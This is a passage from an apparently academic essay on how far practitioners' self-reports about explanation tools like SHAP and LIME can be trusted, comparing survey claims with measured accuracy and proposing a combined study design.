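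They also had a language model rewrite the attributions in more fluent prose, which added only about 2 points. This is a reason for caution about using AI-written text to make SHAP plots clearer, since prose can read better and still help less with prediction. But the predictor was also a language model, and people may benefit from fluency in ways that it doesn't.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predict how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which Hong and Roth describe as a measurable gain. Some of the extra confidence could come from considering the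 same question a second time.

Language models improved much more on the same task, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore can't show that human readers would benefit as much.

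The volunteers' written reasons suggest how an explanation can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. At other times they relied on a detail that seemed relevant and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one such case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would describe police work as dangerous.

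## How much weight self-reported difficulties deserve

GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate. If the researchers had asked only whether the explanations helped, they would have judged the explanations a success. Yet most of the evidence on practitioners' difficulties comes from surveys and interviews. Whether to believe an answer depends largely on whether the person could observe what they are reporting.

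### From "I could not install it" to "it is faithful"

Someone who reports that they could not install a tool saw the installation fail, so the report is close to direct evidence of the difficulty. They may still be wrong about the cause, for example if they blame SHAP when they have an incompatible version of NumPy. The next release may also fix the problem. Other people can run the same command and see whether it fails for them too.

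Someone who says "I do not know how to check it" is reporting on their own knowledge, and research on political surveys gives some reason to believe such admissions. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007) asked people who had answered "don't know" to factual questions to give their best guess, and they did no better than chance. This is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that cautious people answer "don't know" even when they have partial knowledge.

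When many people answer "don't know" to a survey question, those who do answer may also be unsure. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of "don't know" answers explained about half of the variation in the other respondents' average confidence in their answers. If the same holds for explanation tools, then when many practitioners don't know how to check an explanation, many of the rest may be unsure of their own checks. The comparison is loose, because a fact about politics is simpler than a method for testing software.

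In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 people said they didn't know how to check explanation quality, but only eight said they hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct. If everyone answered both questions, at least seven of the 15 had checked in some way. They may have compared the explanation with expert knowledge, for example, without knowing whether that was good enough.

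A self-reported difficulty is good evidence of a gap, but the gap may be in the respondent's training or in the available guidance. A beginner who has never heard of a deletion test would choose the same survey option as a specialist who knows that two accepted tests can contradict each other. A short course would help the beginner, but the specialist needs better research.

"I understood it" is much weaker evidence. People have to check their idea of a model against the model itself, which they usually can't see, so a mistaken reading of a plot may feel the same as a correct one. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), a meta-analysis of education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge correlated most strongly with their motivation and satisfaction. The correlation with what they had learned was only moderate, and it remained weaker than the one with motivation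 even when learners had practised rating themselves and received feedback. People who say they understood an explanation may therefore be partly reporting that they liked it.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed that satisfaction can reveal little. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the correct ages after each one. One group also received useful explanations, another received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

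People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones, but those given useful explanations made smaller errors in the test and earned larger bonuses. The empty explanations gave no detectable advantage over no explanation. The useful group also earned more than the group without explanations, although the difference in their average errors was not quite significant (p = 0.073). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, not whether SHAP or LIME produces useful ones.

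Calling an explanation faithful is a claim about the model, and people can't verify it by looking at the explanation. They first have to define what a correct explanation would be. Haufe and colleagues complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features LIME ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. People can test a more specific claim, such as "the classifier relies on the word 'Posting'", by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

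### What is a claim of understanding worth?

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the people who saw fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% of those whose explanations were 55% correct.

Imagine 200 people, half of whom see fully correct explanations and half 55%-correct ones. At these rates, 59 people in the first half and 37 in the second would claim to understand. If all we know about someone is that they made this claim, the probability that their explanation was fully correct is 59 out of 96, or about 61%. Before the claim it was 50%. The same calculation in odds is

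$$\frac{P(\text{fully correct} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{55\% correct} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.59}{0.37} \approx 1.6$$

The claim therefore multiplies the odds of a fully correct explanation by about 1.6, whatever the odds were before. For example, it would raise a probability of 20% to about 29%.

The calculation assumes that every explanation is either fully correct or 55% correct, and that the person making the claim resembles Baer and colleagues' participants, who were online volunteers with degrees. It also assumes that the percentages are accurate, but they come from groups of 51 and 48 people. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.0 to 2.4, so the claim could leave an even chance almost unchanged or raise it to about 70%.

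Several claims are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If six out of ten people claimed to understand the same explanation, that would raise a 50% chance to about 75%. But ten people who look at the same attractive plot may all be impressed for the same reason, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

When people don't claim to understand, that is also evidence. By the same method, it would lower the probability of a fully correct explanation from 50% to about 39%, a decrease as large as the increase a claim produces. Complaints aren't more reliable than praise just because they are negative. A report of a failed installation is strong evidence because the person saw it happen, but "I don't understand how this AI works" can reflect a bad explanation, a hard task or a lack of concentration.

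### Why confidence was a better guide in one study

Among the 197 data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed, confidence in understanding the plots correlated with accuracy in reading them (r = 0.49). In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the correlations between people's ratings and their accuracy averaged at most 0.24. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone with above-average confidence would also have above-average accuracy about 66% of the time in the first study and at most about 58% in the second, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

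Both figures are within the normal range for people judging their own abilities. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance. Correlations in the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language competence. The correlation was stronger when people rated a specific ability and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. For example, basketball players should judge their free-throw shooting more accurately than their athleticism.

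Kaur and colleagues' survey met more of these conditions. Respondents rated their confidence four times, each time just after answering a question about a plot, which could be as simple as finding the third-longest bar. Baer and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of "how the AI works" only once, after 40 predictions about unfamiliar lines, in which they had to work out a hidden rule.

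The samples also differed. Kaur and colleagues' respondents ranged from near-beginners to experienced data scientists, and the more experienced ones read the plots better. This wide range of ability may have raised the correlation, because larger differences are easier to notice. The choice of tools may have raised it too. Users of the additive model were more accurate and more confident than SHAP users, so pooling the two groups would produce some correlation even if nobody in either group could judge their own accuracy.

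The gap between the studies may also be smaller than it looks, because Baer and colleagues' average includes two groups whose accuracy was mostly luck. In the group with fully correct explanations, the lowest of the five correlations was 0.28. That group had only 51 people, so the 95% interval is wide, running from about 0 to 0.52, and includes 0.49.

A correlation also doesn't show whether people's ratings are too high. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.32 between estimated and actual performance. On average, the worst quarter of performers overestimated themselves by 37 percentile points, and the best quarter underestimated themselves by 20. The true averages of these groups are about the 12th and 88th percentiles, so they must have placed themselves near the 50th and 68th. The best quarter still rated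 themselves higher than the worst did, but only by about 18 points, when the real gap was 75. A practitioner who reports average understanding could therefore be among the weakest.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* found that highly confident SHAP users generally answered the tasks correctly, but the seven users with average confidence had the highest median comprehension score (14, compared with 10 for high confidence and 11 for low). With groups this small, a few individuals could easily change the order.

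### When complaints mislead

A faithful explanation can be hard to read. Truss and colleagues describe SHAP's summary plot, which uses the position and colour of dots to show each feature's importance, the direction and size of its effects, and how the cases are distributed. Readers may reasonably complain that this is too much to take in at once.

Suppose a loan model adds 3 points for every $1,000 of income if the applicant owns a home, and subtracts 3 if the applicant rents. A faithful plot would need two lines, labeled for owners and renters. A chart of average effects could show one short bar for income, suggesting that income hardly matters. Most people would find the bar easier to read, so a team that chose the version with fewer complaints would choose the misleading bar chart.

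People can also complain about information that helps. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, six SHAP users said that information about the model's mistakes hadn't helped at all and had confused them more. Yet participants' scores rose significantly after they saw examples of mistakes and counterfactual explanations. The six who complained may not have been among those who improved, and some of the gain may have come from practice. But seeing the mistakes may also have made people less sure of a simple, wrong idea about the model.

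In other complaints, respondents notice a real problem but blame the wrong thing. When Kaur and colleagues scrambled only the explanations, their respondents doubted the model. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar risk with fairness, where people could take a high score for gender as proof of discrimination when the model is using gender only to correct another measurement. Their medical model used age in this way to correct blood pressure.

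Even so, complaints shouldn't be dismissed just because few people make them. In Kaur and colleagues' hands-on study, the participant who objected to the mismatched scales was right, and many who didn't complain had misread the plots.

A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret, since people don't report faults they haven't noticed, such as the SHAP error that affected some tree models. Ranking problems by number of complaints will therefore put problems that stop people working above wrong answers they don't notice.

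### How precise is 15 out of 34?

Even accurate reports can give a poor estimate of how common a problem is. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, contains every true share $p$ that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. For 15 people out of 34, these are the values that satisfy

$$|0.441 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{34}}$$

The solutions range from about 29% to 61%, so the true share could be under a third or well over half, even though the published figure of 44.1% looks exact.

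| Difficulty | Respondents (of 34) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking explanation quality | 15 | 44% | 29% to 61% |
| Fitting the method into a workflow | 13 | 38% | 24% to 55% |
| Choosing parameters | 9 | 26% | 15% to 43% |
| Finding an off-the-shelf implementation | 4 | 12% | 5% to 27% |

The intervals don't allow a direct comparison of two difficulties, because the same 34 people answered about both. Only people who selected exactly one of the two help to show which is more common. If the difficulties were equally common, each of these people would be equally likely to have selected either one. The published totals don't show how many people selected both, but they do set a minimum and a maximum.

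The survey supports the conclusion that checking quality is a more common problem than finding an implementation, at least among people like these respondents, however many of them reported both. If nobody selected both, the split is 15 to 4, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 2% of the time. If all four who couldn't find an implementation also had trouble checking quality, the split is 11 to 0, which is even less likely to happen by chance.

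Fifteen respondents reported difficulty checking quality, 13 reported difficulty fitting the method into a workflow, and 9 reported difficulty choosing parameters, but some may have reported more than one of these. Among respondents who selected only one of the first two difficulties, the split could range from 15 to 13 if nobody selected both to 2 to 0 if the overlap was as large as possible. Chance would often produce either split, so the survey can't show which difficulty is more common. The same range for checking quality and choosing parameters is 15 to 9 through 6 to 0. Chance could easily produce the first split (p = 0.31) but would produce the second less often (p = 0.03). Moshkovitz and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many people selected each combination of answers.

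### Who answered, and what could they say?

These calculations treat the 34 respondents as a random sample of practitioners, but the respondents volunteered. People who liked explanation tools may have been more likely to take part, as may people with complaints about them. A larger survey that recruited the same way would have narrower intervals, but its estimate could be just as biased.

People who gave up on a tool are especially likely to be missing from surveys of its users. Suppose 100 practitioners try an explanation tool and 50 of them can't work out how to check its output. If 25 of those 50 stop using it, along with 10 of the other 50, then 65 users remain. A survey of those users would find that 25 of 65, or 38%, don't know how to check explanations, down from 50% of those who tried the tool, so the tool would appear to have improved because people had stopped using it.

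Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about a recent project that used an explanation method, and Roy and colleagues excluded anyone who had never used one. Someone who tried and failed to install SHAP might not consider that a project, or might not count as a user. Only one of the 34 respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey said the method hadn't helped at all. Complete failures may be rare, or people who experienced them may not have answered.

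The survey may also overstate concern about checking quality and understate problems with integration, because 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Academics have to defend their methods to reviewers, so they may worry more about checking quality. They less often have to keep a tool running inside a company's software or explain a decision to a customer. The published results don't separate the two groups, but six people in industry are too few for the comparison to show much. If three of them had trouble checking quality, the interval for industry would run from 19% to 81%.

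Two-thirds of the people who looked for faults in Weber's house-price model were students. A student may miss a fault because the plot is unclear or because they have never cleaned a real dataset, and only the unclear plot is a flaw in the tool. Kaur and colleagues recruited through social media and through mailing lists at a large technology company, which brought in more working data scientists but gave one employer a large influence on the sample.

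Listing possible answers also affects what people report, because a list reminds them of problems they might have forgotten but makes them less likely to mention anything that isn't on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues listed seven difficulties, none of which was that explanation methods contradict each other. Roy and colleagues did list this problem, and it was the one respondents most often chose as affecting them most. The two surveys therefore can't show whether checking quality or disagreement is the bigger problem.

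People may understand the same question differently. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents how they had checked that explanations were correct, some users of interpretable models apparently thought the question was whether the explanations were useful to experts. Three of the nine reported a user study and none reported a quantitative metric. If so, their answers can't be compared directly with those of SHAP users.

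### What only users can report

Self-reports remain essential because users know what they are trying to do and what stops them. Researchers who don't ask them may test something that doesn't matter to anyone. Kaur and colleagues chose the faults to plant in their data based on problems that six data scientists had described from their daily work. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they considered a disagreement between explanations, then used their answers to measure how often explanation methods disagreed.

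People's experience of a tool also affects whether they use it. A faithful explanation can't help someone who has abandoned the tool out of frustration, and people can report frustration directly. Developers' opinions of a tool, even unfair ones, are relevant to whether they will keep using it. Practitioners may also be better judges than the public. According to a review that Shymanski and colleagues cite, satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts, who know more about the subject and the system.

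Ratings sometimes identify the better tool. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, the additive model did better than SHAP both on ratings of confidence and effort and on the test of accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues' participants, however, preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer errors. Ratings may therefore be more reliable for comparing how easy two plots are to read than for comparing how well people decide with them, but two studies are not enough to establish this.

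Another argument for self-reports is that the alternatives are flawed. Moshkovitz and colleagues call metrics mathematically precise but practically meaningless if nobody has checked them against real tasks. Haufe and colleagues' example showed that a deletion test can reward the wrong features, and Rong and colleagues add that automated scores may not reflect what people prefer.

These are good reasons to distrust a metric, but they don't make opinions a better measure of faithfulness. An unreliable deletion score doesn't make a developer any better at seeing inside a neural network. Questionnaires have the same validation problem. Baer and colleagues took their five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which they note is widely used although nobody has properly tested whether it measures what it is supposed to. The case for self-reports is strongest for goals, obstacles and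 willingness to use a tool, which metrics aren't designed to measure.

### Asking and testing the same people

A study that collected both kinds of evidence from the same practitioners could show which reports to believe. Parts of it already exist. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) had people without AI expertise use explanations to choose the most accurate of three models, and also asked them 13 questions about their comprehension, acceptance and trust. Kaur and colleagues combined interviews, practical tasks and ratings, but used different people for their interviews, hands-on study and survey. A fuller design for practitioners could work as follows:

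1. Recruit from lists of people who build models, whether or not they use explanation tools, with set numbers from industry and academia. Record how many decline, and ask those who have abandoned a tool why they stopped.
2. Ask participants to describe their goals and difficulties in their own words before showing them any list. Then ask separately whether they can understand the output and whether they can explain it to someone else.
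3. Have them install a tool and run it on a supplied model, and record the time, the errors and whether they succeed.
4. Give them explanations to read, with questions that have known answers. They rate their confidence after each answer and estimate their total score at the end.
5. Ask whether each explanation is faithful, and let them run the model on altered inputs to find out. Record which checks they choose.
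6. Show them their results, ask them to rate their understanding again, and interview them about any gap between what they said and what they did. A few months later, ask whether they still use the tool at work.

The second rating in step 6 matters because feedback may change it. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. If a short test also made practitioners' ratings more accurate, survey designers could include one before asking how well people understand their tools.

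For steps 4 and 5, the researchers should vary model quality and explanation quality separately, as Baer and colleagues suggest for future work. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, a correct explanation was always right about both the AI and the task. An explanation of a real model can be right about one and wrong about the other, as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
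|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | Accept both | Accept the model, reject the explanation |
| **Faulty model** | Use the explanation to find the fault | Reject both |

The study should include both sound and faulty models, because with only one kind, a practitioner who accepts or rejects everything could look competent. Pairing each kind of model with both accurate and inaccurate explanations would let researchers tell whether someone who says "this explanation is wrong" has found a problem with the explanation or dislikes what it correctly shows about the model. Another group should work with the same models but no explanations, so that the study can also measure whether the tool helps.

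The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. A study needs about 77 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 59% and 37%, or 385 across the four combinations and the group without explanations. That is almost twice as many as answered Kaur and colleagues' survey, and each person would have to take part for several hours. Researchers could recruit fewer people if each participant worked through all five conditions in random order with different datasets, but people who had caught one unfaithful explanation would probably be more suspicious of the next.
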